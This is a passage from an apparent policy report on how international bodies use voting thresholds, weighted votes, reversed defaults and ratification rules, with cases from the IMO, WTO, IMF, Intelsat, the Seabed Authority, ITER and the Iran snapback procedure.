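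Researchers at University College London (UCL), quoted in India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*, took these changes of position as evidence that the American threats had worked. The timing supports that interpretation, but the threats are unlikely to explain every change. The number of delegations voting rose from 103 to 127, so some of the extra support for delay may have come from governments that had not voted in April. A government could also vote to adjourn while still supporting the framework. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) listed China among the framework's open supporters, and suggested that some supporters might welcome the delay because they risked losing a vote on adoption.

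Adoption needed a two-thirds majority, so if only the 49 states that opposed delay had voted yes, 25 votes against would have defeated the framework. Tacit acceptance puts the burden on opponents only after a measure is adopted, and the framework had not been adopted.

UN News (2025) reported that IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez asked delegates not to celebrate the adjournment and told them there were "no winners and losers". UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the adjournment a missed opportunity.

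Support recovered somewhat over the following months. *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*, which gives the UCL group's account of the spring 2026 meeting, counted 59 states that accepted the framework as the basis for further work. At the same meeting the United States, backed by Russia, again asked for explicit acceptance, this time for any amendment to MARPOL's air pollution rules. Liberia, Panama and the Bahamas, which all have large ship registries, were among those wanting a complete overhaul of the draft.

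Members still used the usual timetable for less disputed rules. They adopted stricter limits on ship exhaust in the North-East Atlantic, which had been part of the package delayed in October. According to IMO's *MEPC 84th session* (2026), these limits enter into force on 1 September 2027, 16 months after the meeting ended.

The committee had planned to resume the adjourned session on 4 December 2026, if members confirmed the date. A working group met the week before but did not agree on a text. Most of the states that spoke there still backed the framework's design, according to the UCL account in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). The United States said it could accept rules starting in 2029, but not a carbon tax or an IMO fund. Ship & Bunker's *US Open to 2029 Start for IMO Emissions Deal* (2026) adds that the US threat of countermeasures reportedly remained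 in place.

On 30 November the IMO extended the committee's regular meeting to cover the Friday set aside for the vote. This ruled out a vote that week because, as Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) points out, the framework had been circulated to governments for adoption at the adjourned session, not the regular one. The regular meeting closed on 4 December, and the adjourned session did not reconvene that week.

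Dominguez said that member states were looking for a compromise that could bring them together, and that "the more that the parties come together, the more progress we actually make". Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports the practical argument that forcing a decision could have made it harder to agree on the guidelines, national rules and certificates needed to put the framework into effect.

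Members agreed instead on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. The rules would enter into force in 2029, and the first compliance period would begin in 2030. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline replaces the two fuel standards with one, which would later split into two. Companies could also comply by investing in projects to clean up shipping, and might earn a return on them. That option builds on an idea from a group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq.

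Critics replied that the search for agreement was doing more harm than a vote would have done. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) warned that countries might end up "trading away the ambition" of the earlier deal. The institute also argued that with every year of delay, shipowners order more vessels that will burn fossil fuels for decades. Tonga feared that the remaining differences would be just as hard to settle at the next meeting. Tuvalu's foreign minister, Simon Kofe, spoke of pursuing the matter elsewhere, for example at the International Court of Justice.

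Dominguez was right about implementation, because the IMO cannot collect payments or check fuel without help from the governments that register ships and run ports. A framework adopted by a narrow vote could also have failed later if states with large registries had objected. But compromise has not yet produced an agreement either, and Carbon Brief notes that even the weaker text may not get the votes it needs. If the 59 governments counted in the spring were all entitled to vote and had voted yes, the framework could have passed with up to 29 votes against. By seeking consensus rather than a vote on the framework, members gave the holdouts more power than they have under MARPOL.

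### Rulings and inspections that go ahead by default

Governments can use the same kind of default for decisions about a particular state. The WTO uses the strongest form of this default, reverse consensus, in trade disputes. Under the WTO's predecessor, rulings needed consensus, so the losing government could block them. In 1983, for example, the European Community blocked a ruling against its export subsidies for pasta.

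The WTO's founders reversed the rule in 1995. When a government asks for a panel to hear its complaint, the members must set one up by the second meeting at which the request is on the agenda, unless they all agree not to. They must adopt the panel's report within 60 days of receiving it, unless a party appeals or they all agree to reject it. The same rule applies to trade sanctions if the loser does not comply. To get a ruling rejected, the losing government would need all 165 other members to agree, including the one that won the case, and this has never happened.

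Governments accepted this partly because they also created the Appellate Body, which could correct panels' mistakes. Now that the Appellate Body has no judges, the loser can again block a ruling by appealing. UN sanctions on Iran also returned in 2025 through a reversed default.

Reverse consensus makes it almost impossible to block a decision, but a treaty can set a lower bar. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* says that states should first try to resolve doubts by consulting each other whenever possible, but they can request an inspection without doing so. The inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty and votes within 12 hours to stop it, by a three-quarters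 majority of all its members.

Three quarters of 41 is 30.75, so 31 members must vote to stop the inspection. The accusing state and the inspected state may not vote. If both sit on the Council, the 31 votes must come from the other 39 members, and any nine of those can let the inspection go ahead by voting no, abstaining or staying away. The inspected state cannot refuse to admit the inspectors, although it can take steps to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

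Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by contrast, an on-site inspection would go ahead only if enough states voted for it. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026) explains that any party could request an inspection to clarify whether a nuclear explosion had taken place. The 51-member Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 members would have to vote yes. Twenty-two members could therefore block an inspection by voting no, abstaining or staying away.

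This rule was a late compromise. The United States wanted inspections to be easy to start. China feared that other governments would use them for spying, and wanted to require a two-thirds majority of the Council, or 34 votes. A draft from June 1996 required a simple majority, or 26 votes. Negotiators raised the number to 30 that August to win China's support.

The treaty reverses the default once inspectors are at work. They must report to the Council within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all Council members votes to end it. A state that lost the first vote would need 26 members on its side, four more than it needed to prevent the inspection.

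| Decision | If the Council or membership does nothing | Members that must side with the losing or inspected state |
|---|---|---|
| WTO ruling | The ruling stands | All 165 others, including the winner |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | The inspection goes ahead | 31 of 41, by voting to stop it |
| Starting a test-ban inspection | No inspection | 22 of 51, by not voting yes |
| Continuing a test-ban inspection after the first report | The inspection continues | 26 of 51, by voting to stop it |

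In June 2025, 19 of the 35 members of the IAEA's Board voted to find Iran in breach. If the test-ban Council split in the same proportions over an inspection, about 28 members would vote for it, two short of the 30 needed. If the chemical weapons Council split that way, a challenge inspection would go ahead. Even if every member that had not supported it voted to stop it, they would have only about 19 of the 31 votes they needed.

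Neither procedure has led to an inspection. The test ban treaty is not in force, so its inspectors have only practised, for example in a large exercise in Jordan in 2014. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, but no government has requested a challenge inspection.

In April 2018, after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States and its allies bombed three sites that they linked to Syria's weapons programme. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2019 law article, questions the choice of one of those sites and argues that the coalition missed a good opportunity to ask for an inspection instead.

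Syria would have needed 31 Council members to stop the inspectors, so the voting rule would not have been the main obstacle. But an accuser has to name a site and may have to reveal how it learned about it. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the suspect has moved the evidence, the accuser looks careless and the suspect looks innocent. The accused government may also ask for an inspection in return. When an inspection goes ahead unless enough states object, a government doesn't need allies to get one, but it still has to be willing to make the accusation.

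## Weighted votes, reserved seats and separate chambers

Apart from MARPOL's tonnage test, most of the rules described so far count every government equally. Some organisations instead give certain states more say in most decisions by weighting votes, reserving seats (as the IAEA does), or dividing a council into groups that can each block a decision. These arrangements may give a single state a veto even if the charter never mentions one.

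### When a share of the votes becomes a veto

If a decision needs a share *q* of all the votes in an organisation, a member can block it alone by holding more than 1 − *q*, because the others then hold less than *q* between them. Blocking alone therefore takes more than a third of the votes when the threshold is two thirds, and more than 15 per cent when it is 85 per cent.

The IMF, which lends to governments in financial trouble, gives members votes mainly according to their quotas, the sums they commit to the Fund. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, puts the American share of the votes at 16.49 per cent, which is enough to block the major decisions that need 85 per cent. No other country can do this alone. Most loans need only half the votes, so the United States cannot stop them without allies.

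The same calculation applies to the World Bank, whose lending arms each have their own votes. The Bank's thresholds in the table come from a survey of voting structures by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. The American shares come from the World Bank's *United States* (2026).

| Decision | Votes needed | A larger share than this blocks alone | US share | Can the US block alone? |
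|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, most loans | 50% | 50% | 16.49% | No |
| IMF, changes to quotas or the charter | 85% | 15% | 16.49% | Yes |
| World Bank's main lending arm, new capital | 75% | 25% | 16.05% | No |
| World Bank's main lending arm, changes to the charter | 85% | 15% | 16.05% | Yes |
| World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, changes to the charter | 80% | 20% | 9.56% | No |

The United States holds its vetoes by margins of between one and two percentage points. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), it has let its share fall over time to let new countries join and to reduce its own financial commitment, but has taken care to keep its veto.

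The IMF has a formula for calculating quotas, but members usually apply it only to new quotas. According to a Boston University report (2025), changing the formula takes 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, or the European members together, can block a new one. Redistributing all quotas strictly by the existing formula would also need American votes, and by the report's calculations it would reduce the American share to 13.99 per cent and end the veto.

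In December 2023 the IMF's members approved a quota increase that, as Lawder and Shalal reported, kept the existing balance of shares and therefore the American veto. The increase could not take effect without the United States, whose participation needed authorization from Congress. The Biden and Trump administrations both asked for that authorization, but Congress had not granted it by December 2025, so the increase was still on hold.

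### Why votes are not the same as power

A member with twice as many votes does not necessarily have twice as much influence on the result. The Banzhaf index, a common measure of influence, is based on every combination of members with enough votes to pass a decision. A member is decisive in a combination if the decision would fail without that member's votes. A member's index is the number of combinations in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

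If three members, A, B and C, have 50, 49 and 1 votes and a decision needs 51, three combinations can pass it: A with B, A with C, and all three together. A is decisive in all three combinations. B is decisive only when it joins A without C, and C only when it joins A without B. A therefore holds three of the five decisive positions, and B and C hold one each.

| Member | Votes | Power if 51 votes are needed | Power if 85 are needed | Power if 100 are needed |
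|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60% | 50% | 33% |
| B | 49 | 20% | 50% | 33% |
| C | 1 | 20% | 0% | 33% |

At a threshold of 51, B has 49 times as many votes as C but no more power, because A needs one partner and either is enough. At 85, A needs B, and C's vote never matters. At 100, every member has a veto, so the weights make no difference.

A can block decisions at all three thresholds, yet its power falls as the threshold rises, because first B and then C gain a veto as well. Something similar happens in the IMF. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites the voting theorist Dennis Leech's finding that American power is much greater than the country's share of the votes, but drops steeply as the required majority rises. Leech also concluded that the 85 per cent rule severely limits the Fund's ability to make decisions. The rule gives the United States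 a secure veto, but also requires it to win over almost everyone else when it wants a major change itself.

The index assumes that every combination of members is equally likely to vote together, which is rarely true of governments. The IMF's Executive Board, which handles daily business, also seldom holds formal votes. The index therefore measures what the rules make possible, but is a poor guide to how a particular dispute will end.

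### Intelsat's American majority

The United States had 61 per cent of the votes in Intelsat, an organisation founded in 1964 to build a worldwide system of communications satellites. Intelsat's founding treaty, which appears in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each participant a quota that fixed its votes and its share of the costs and satellites. Britain's quota was 8.4 per cent, and France and West Germany had 6.1 per cent each. The American share of the estimated $200 million cost was $122 million.

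The quotas were based on expected use. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the negotiators estimated use from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

The governing committee had to try for unanimity. If it failed, a majority of the votes cast decided ordinary matters. The United States held 61 of the 100 votes under the original quotas, so it could win alone and its Banzhaf index was 100 per cent. Fourteen matters, including the type of satellite, budgets, charges, large contracts and launches, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 73.5 votes under the original quotas. Passing any of these therefore required the United States and other members with at least 12.5 votes between them.

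The Americans needed 12.5 votes beyond their own. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so the other four had to come from Europe, where Britain, France or West Germany could each supply enough. If the committee had not decided after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 votes for certain decisions about the first satellites, so Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly enough to meet it without European support.

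| Decision | Votes needed, if all 100 are cast | Could the US pass it without Europe? | Could a united Europe (30.5 votes) block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | More than 50 | Yes, alone | No |
| Fourteen key matters | 73.5 | No | Yes |
| Some of these after 60 days | 69.5 | Yes, with Canada, Australia and Japan | No |

The treaty also protected the American majority as membership grew. Every founder's quota shrank in proportion when other countries joined, but newcomers could receive no more than 17 per cent in total, so the United States would keep at least 83 per cent of its original 61, or 50.6 per cent of all votes. Europe had no such protection. Once newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4 per cent of the votes, they could join Canada, Australia and Japan to supply the 12.5 that the Americans needed. Europe's main safeguard was that newcomers' quotas were among the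 fourteen key matters.

### Why both sides accepted the terms

The United States could have built a satellite system alone. Forethought argues that it chose an international one chiefly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and that imposing a system would have spoiled that victory. The United States also needed other countries to provide ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. American officials kept the first negotiations small because they expected developing countries to demand one vote each. The officials insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight to the Europeans, and the 60-day rule shows how useful those three countries could be.

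European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realized that they lacked the technology, so they bargained together instead. According to a note in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*, in March 1964 they turned down an American proposal for separate bilateral talks and said they were "determined to negotiate in common". They obtained access to the technology, a say in the main decisions and a preference in contracts when competing bids were equally good. The two sides also agreed to negotiate permanent arrangements later, by which time both expected Europe's bargaining position to be stronger.

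The permanent agreement took effect in 1973, after two years of talks. A participant interviewed by the COMSAT History Project recalled that the central issue was how to internationalise an organisation that had been "very much a creature of the United States". Japan and Australia broke the deadlock with a package of compromises in 1970. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) created an assembly in which each state had one vote and substantive decisions required two thirds of those present and voting. On the board that ran the satellite system, members' votes still depended on how much they used it, but the American share could not exceed 40 per cent.

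That cap alone would not have ended the American veto, because important board decisions needed two thirds of the weighted votes and 40 per cent was enough to block them. But Forethought notes that a decision could also pass with the support of all but three board members, whatever their share of the votes, so the United States needed three allies to block one. The Council of the European Union has a similar safeguard. Its laws normally need support from governments representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, but a proposal that falls short still passes unless at least four governments oppose it, so the three largest members cannot block it by themselves.

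### Chambers at the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction, gives every state one vote but divides its 36-member Council into four chambers. Four large consumers of seabed minerals form one chamber, the four largest investors in seabed mining form another, and four countries that export the same minerals form a third. Most of the other 24 members are developing countries, which make up the fourth chamber.

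A decision on substance needs two thirds of the Council's votes and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. In a chamber of four, three no votes are enough, so three investor countries can stop a decision that the other 33 members support. Under the two-thirds rule alone, blocking it would take 13 of the 36 members. No country can block a decision alone, except one on sharing out the proceeds of mining, which needs the agreement of the whole Council.

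The United States has never joined the Authority. The official record only partly supports Forethought's explanation that this was because the Authority refused to adopt weighted voting. When President Reagan rejected the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in July 1982, he listed several objections to its mining rules, including that the Authority's decision-making would not give the United States a role that protected its interests. Governments revised the rules in a 1994 agreement, which introduced the chambers and reserved a seat among the consumers for the country with the largest economy when the Convention took effect, which was the United States.

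The US government signed the 1994 agreement, and President Clinton asked the Senate to approve it along with the Convention, which the Senate has not done. The voting rules were one reason the United States refused the Convention in 1982, but twelve years later the government was willing to accept one vote per state with a reserved seat and a chamber that could block decisions. Its later absence therefore does not show that only weighted voting could have persuaded it to join.

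### ITER's weighted votes and unanimous decisions

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, has seven members: China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community. Forethought puts Europe's contribution at 45.6 per cent and each other member's at 9.1 per cent. The treaty text in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) requires members to seek consensus on most matters and, if they fail, to vote with weights that reflect their contributions. It leaves the exact weights and thresholds to rules of procedure, which the members must adopt unanimously.

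If votes matched contributions exactly and a simple majority decided, Europe would dominate with less than half of the votes. It could pass a decision with any one partner, while the other six members could defeat Europe only if they all voted together. Europe would hold 62 of the 74 decisive positions, or 84 per cent of the power, and each other member would hold under 3 per cent.

The largest questions require unanimity. This applies to twelve of the 26 powers that the treaty gives ITER's Council, including the choice of Director-General, the total budget, changes to cost sharing, new members, loans and proposed amendments to the treaty. On all of these, a country that pays 9.1 per cent has the same veto as Europe. The Council can use weighted votes for smaller matters such as the annual budget, senior appointments and technical documents. Europe also has a formal veto over decisions on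 safety, licensing and environmental protection, which affect it most directly as the host.

### What weighting gains and what it costs

Supporters of weighted voting argue that powerful states will not join without it. Their best evidence is Intelsat, where the United States gave up sole control of a technology in which it led, on terms that guaranteed it a majority. The IMF also provides some evidence. The United States is still its largest contributor, and the Congressional Research Service reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reaffirmed American support for it while asking for reforms.

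Powerful states have also joined many bodies that gave them no extra votes. The United States and the Soviet Union joined the IAEA, where reserved seats gave them a lasting presence but only one vote each. Western governments accepted equal votes in the WTO's predecessor because, in Forethought's account, it was mainly a place to negotiate and was easy to leave. China, India, Russia and the United States joined ITER even though Europe pays far more than any of them and would be expected to have far more votes. Unanimity rules protected them. Weighted votes seem to matter most to a powerful state when other members could otherwise spend its money or run a system it depends on.

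Critics of weighted voting say that it makes an organisation lose legitimacy with the countries it does not favour. China's share of the world economy, for example, rose from 3.6 per cent in 2000 to 17.7 per cent in 2024, but its votes in the IMF and the World Bank did not keep up. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a widely recognized motive for China's creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016. China holds 26.4 per cent of the votes there, the largest share and enough to block any decision that needs a three-quarters majority. The United States has not joined the new bank, and China has stayed in the IMF and the World Bank.

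The new bank has faced the same complaint about its largest member. Its communications director, a Canadian, resigned in 2023 and alleged that the Chinese Communist Party dominated the bank. Canada then suspended its participation indefinitely. Intelsat faced a similar objection from the beginning. The US Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State* records Soviet concern about an American majority based on telephone traffic. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, though it remained small.

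The harm to poorer countries is harder to measure. The G-24, a group of developing countries, has argued that their under-representation damages the IMF's "legitimacy and credibility". The Congressional Research Service adds that governments may be less willing to borrow from institutions they see as dominated by the West, or to follow their advice. The IMF has 191 members and had 21 active lending programmes, worth $115 billion, in November 2025, but this is weak evidence that borrowers accept the way it votes, because a government in a financial crisis may have few other lenders.

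Much of the damage comes from weights that no longer match the facts members based them on. Intelsat's founders planned for this by calling their first arrangements interim and requiring the United States to convene a conference on permanent ones. The old rules stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so the Americans could have stalled, but they accepted the 40 per cent cap after securing the early decisions they cared about most, such as the type of satellite. The IMF's members also review their quotas regularly, but the United States has kept enough votes to reject any result that would end its veto.

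## Vetoes after the vote: enforcement, ratification and withdrawal

The United States has defended its IMF veto for eight decades, but in 1946 it offered to give up its UN Security Council veto over punishment for violating atomic controls. Its plan for the international control of atomic energy would have removed that veto for all permanent members. The Soviet Union refused, and the IAEA, founded in 1957, still depends on the Council for compulsory measures.

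### The Baruch Plan

The first resolution of the UN General Assembly, in January 1946, created an Atomic Energy Commission made up of Canada and the 11 states then on the Security Council. On 14 June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

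Most of this came from an earlier American report, prepared under Dean Acheson at the State Department. Baruch added the punishment, and told the commission that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". With a veto, a permanent member that secretly built a bomb could have blocked any action against itself.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted states to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before they set up controls, and he rejected any change to the veto. The Soviet Union had few allies in the United Nations in 1946, so without a veto it would have depended on the goodwill of a Western majority. In December its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, narrowed the dispute by accepting that no state should be able to veto the daily work of inspectors, but he insisted on keeping the veto in the Security Council.

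On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The commission could only send its report to the Security Council, where in June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution to approve the commission's proposals. The General Assembly endorsed them that November, but only as a recommendation. Mayhew describes six years of "near fruitless debate" in the commission, mostly over where inspectors could go and what they could measure, before the United Nations dissolved it in 1952.

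Acheson blamed Baruch's clause for the failure. In his memoir *Present at the Creation* (1969), he argued that Moscow could only read the promise of swift punishment as an American threat of war, since no other country was strong enough to punish the Soviet Union. The historian Barton Bernstein concluded in *The Quest for Security* (1974) that neither government would take the risks the other required. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would have had to rely on those inspections when giving up their bombs. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) treats the plan's wording as even less important, because Stalin wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans offered.

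The timing supports Holloway, since the first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the commission voted. The long argument over inspectors' access also suggests that the plan would have struggled even without the veto clause. The clause probably made refusal easier to defend, but it is hard to show that dropping it would have produced a treaty.

Although the plan failed, the IAEA's Statute draws the same distinction Molotov did. The veto does not apply to the inspectors' work, but it still applies in the Security Council.

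### Iran's case reaches the Security Council

The Security Council has 15 members. A resolution needs nine yes votes and fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes no. An abstention by a permanent member does not count as a veto. Procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting, also need nine votes, but no state can veto them. Changing these rules would require an amendment to the UN Charter, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

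The IAEA can cut off its assistance to a state in breach and suspend that state's membership rights, but it needs the UN Security Council to ban arms sales or freeze assets. When the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Council in 2006, the Council first ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear work and then, in December, unanimously imposed sanctions. Further resolutions tightened the sanctions over the next four years.

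Russia and China had condemned the September 2026 referral before it reached the Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called it "an exercise in futility" (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). The American ambassador to the IAEA, Wells Griffith, hoped that taking up the case would "underscore the collective will" of other governments, according to the Arms Control Association.

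The Council met on 27 October. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran to give inspectors information and access "without any further delay". Russia disputed the meeting's legality, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. The referral gave Grossi a public hearing, but it brought no new sanctions and did not get inspectors into the bombed sites. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in September that Iran would accept verification only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

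New sanctions would in any case have duplicated many that had returned a year earlier through a procedure that Russia and China could not veto.

### How a veto came to work for enforcement

In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. Western governments wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran broke its promises, but Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to restore them. The negotiators therefore agreed that the Council would vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief, so that any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution.

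The procedure, known as snapback, had four steps:

1. A state in the deal notified the Council that another was failing to perform its commitments to a significant degree.
2. If no Council member proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one.
3. The Council had to vote on it within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the Council had not adopted such a resolution by then, the old sanctions returned.

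Keeping the sanctions lifted required a new resolution, so any permanent member, including the United States, Britain or France, could restore them with a veto. Russia and China gave up the power to protect Iran with theirs. The arrangement resembles the WTO's reverse consensus, except that not every participant could restore the sanctions alone. Britain or France could both send the notification and cast the veto, but Germany, which has no permanent seat, could send the notification and needed an ally to cast the veto. The arrangement would expire with Resolution 2231 in October 2025 if nobody had triggered snapback.

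France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. South Korea, which held the Security Council's presidency, proposed the required resolution as a formality, according to Iran International. Only four members voted on 19 September to keep the sanctions lifted. On 26 September China and Russia tried to gain time with a resolution to extend the relief, which also got four votes. Britain's ambassador, Barbara Woodward, justified voting no by citing more than 60 IAEA reports on Iran's nuclear escalation, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions*. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York, which was already 28 September in Europe.

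Both resolutions failed without a veto because each fell five votes short of the required nine. Iran's supporters could not have saved the sanctions relief even by winning over five more members, because the United States, Britain and France could each have vetoed the resolutions.

### The dispute over whether the sanctions exist

Russia and China say snapback never happened. Russia argues that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council has finished with the Iranian nuclear question, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. China adds that the United States caused the crisis by leaving the deal in 2018 and later attacking Iran. France, the United Kingdom and the United States regard the sanctions as binding, and the UN Secretariat has put the sanctions list back on its website.

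The expiry argument depends on showing that the European notification was invalid. Under Resolution 2231's own terms, it would not expire on schedule if the old sanctions had already returned, and by the Western account they had returned three weeks earlier. Russia and China argue that the notification was invalid because the three European governments had broken their own side of the deal and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. No court or other body was responsible for ruling on such objections, and the resolution required only a notification from a state in the deal that believed there was significant non-performance.

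The United States had tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the 15 Council members rejected its claim that it was still a participant, the Council's president took no action, and the United Nations did not restore the sanctions. In 2025 the three European governments were still in the deal, and most of the Council accepted their notification. The procedure removed the Russian and Chinese vetoes, but it still relied on other governments and UN officials to accept a notification as valid.

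Russia and China have since weakened the restored sanctions by blocking the bodies that monitor them. Every Council member sits on the sanctions committee, which works by consensus, so either country can hold up its reports and appointments. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed members for a panel of experts to investigate violations, but the committee never approved them, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). In a UN transcript, Russia tells the Council that it and China also blocked the Council's work programme for March 2026 over the issue.

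In June 2026 Russia objected to holding a meeting about the committee, and the Council overruled it by 11 votes to 2, with Russia and China against and Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. According to a UN summary, Liberia warned against allowing "procedural disagreement to become a substitute for action". Liberia wanted UN staff to report on the sanctions until the committee could work again. On 17 September the United States proposed extending the expert panel's mandate for a year. The votes were the same as in June, but this time the Russian and Chinese votes were vetoes.

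| Date | Proposal | Yes | No | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Keep sanctions lifted | 4 | 9 | 2 | Fails, so sanctions return |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend sanctions relief | 4 | 9 | 2 | Fails, so sanctions return |
| June 2026 | Hold a meeting on the committee | 11 | 2 | 2 | Passes, because no veto applies |
| 17 September 2026 | Extend the expert panel | 11 | 2 | 2 | Fails, because of two vetoes |

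The panel's mandate ran out on 26 September 2026. Opponents only had to block its renewal, as with the WTO's judges. The 2015 negotiators had reversed the default for the sanctions but not for the panel, whose mandate still needed a vote every year.

Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto. *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (Global Issues, 2026) explains that the Assembly debated the Iran veto on 1 October but could not override it. France has raised the possibility of a monitoring team outside the United Nations. Western and Asian governments set one up for North Korea after Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel on North Korea in March 2024. Such a team can publish evidence, but it has no UN mandate, and the states it accuses are likely to ignore it.

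The sanctions still affect Iran because many governments and banks apply them, but Russia apparently does not. In an editorial reflecting American government views, VOA accused Russia of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026 in breach of the restored sanctions. Snapback reversed the vote on whether the sanctions should exist, but it could not force a government that rejected the result to apply them.

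### Ratification as a veto

A treaty can also give states a veto at ratification. The nuclear test ban of 1996, which the General Assembly adopted over India's objection, cannot enter into force until 44 states named in an annex have ratified it. All 44 had taken part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors for power or research. Any one of them can keep the treaty out of force for everyone by not ratifying it.

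Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position. More than 170 other states have ratified, but the treaty cannot enter into force without all nine.

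Negotiators chose this rule because a test ban without the states able to build nuclear weapons would have achieved little. Britain, China and Russia in particular wanted India, Israel and Pakistan to be bound before they themselves were. But the rule gives no government much reason to go first. If eight of the nine ratified, the treaty would still not be in force, and the ninth could ask for something in return for ratifying. Buchanan and Tullock's warning about holdouts under unanimity applies here because all 44 listed states must ratify.

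Even a minority inside one country can hold the veto. The US Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, so 34 of its 100 members can stop one. In October 1999 the Senate voted 48 to 51 on the test ban treaty, which needed 67 yes votes. The senators who voted no also kept the treaty from entering into force in every other country.

The treaty still has some value despite the rule. Governments that signed it pay for a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions, and the organisation preparing to run the treaty recently held a major field exercise in Namibia, according to the Arms Control Association.

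Treaties that need only a certain number of ratifications avoid this problem.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Could one state keep it out of force? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | 44 named states | Yes, any of the 44 | Not in force |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change, 1997 | 55 states, including developed countries with 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | Not at first, but Russia could after the United States refused | In force since 2005 |
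| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Any 65 states | No | In force since 1997 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Any 50 states | No | In force since 2021 |

The Kyoto rule was a compromise that set a minimum share of emissions without naming any state. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent of the emissions that counted and Russia for 17, so neither could block the protocol alone. After the United States rejected it in 2001, the remaining countries accounted for about 64 per cent, but only 47 without Russia, so the American refusal gave Russia a de facto veto. Russia delayed ratification until November 2004, by which time the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the WTO.

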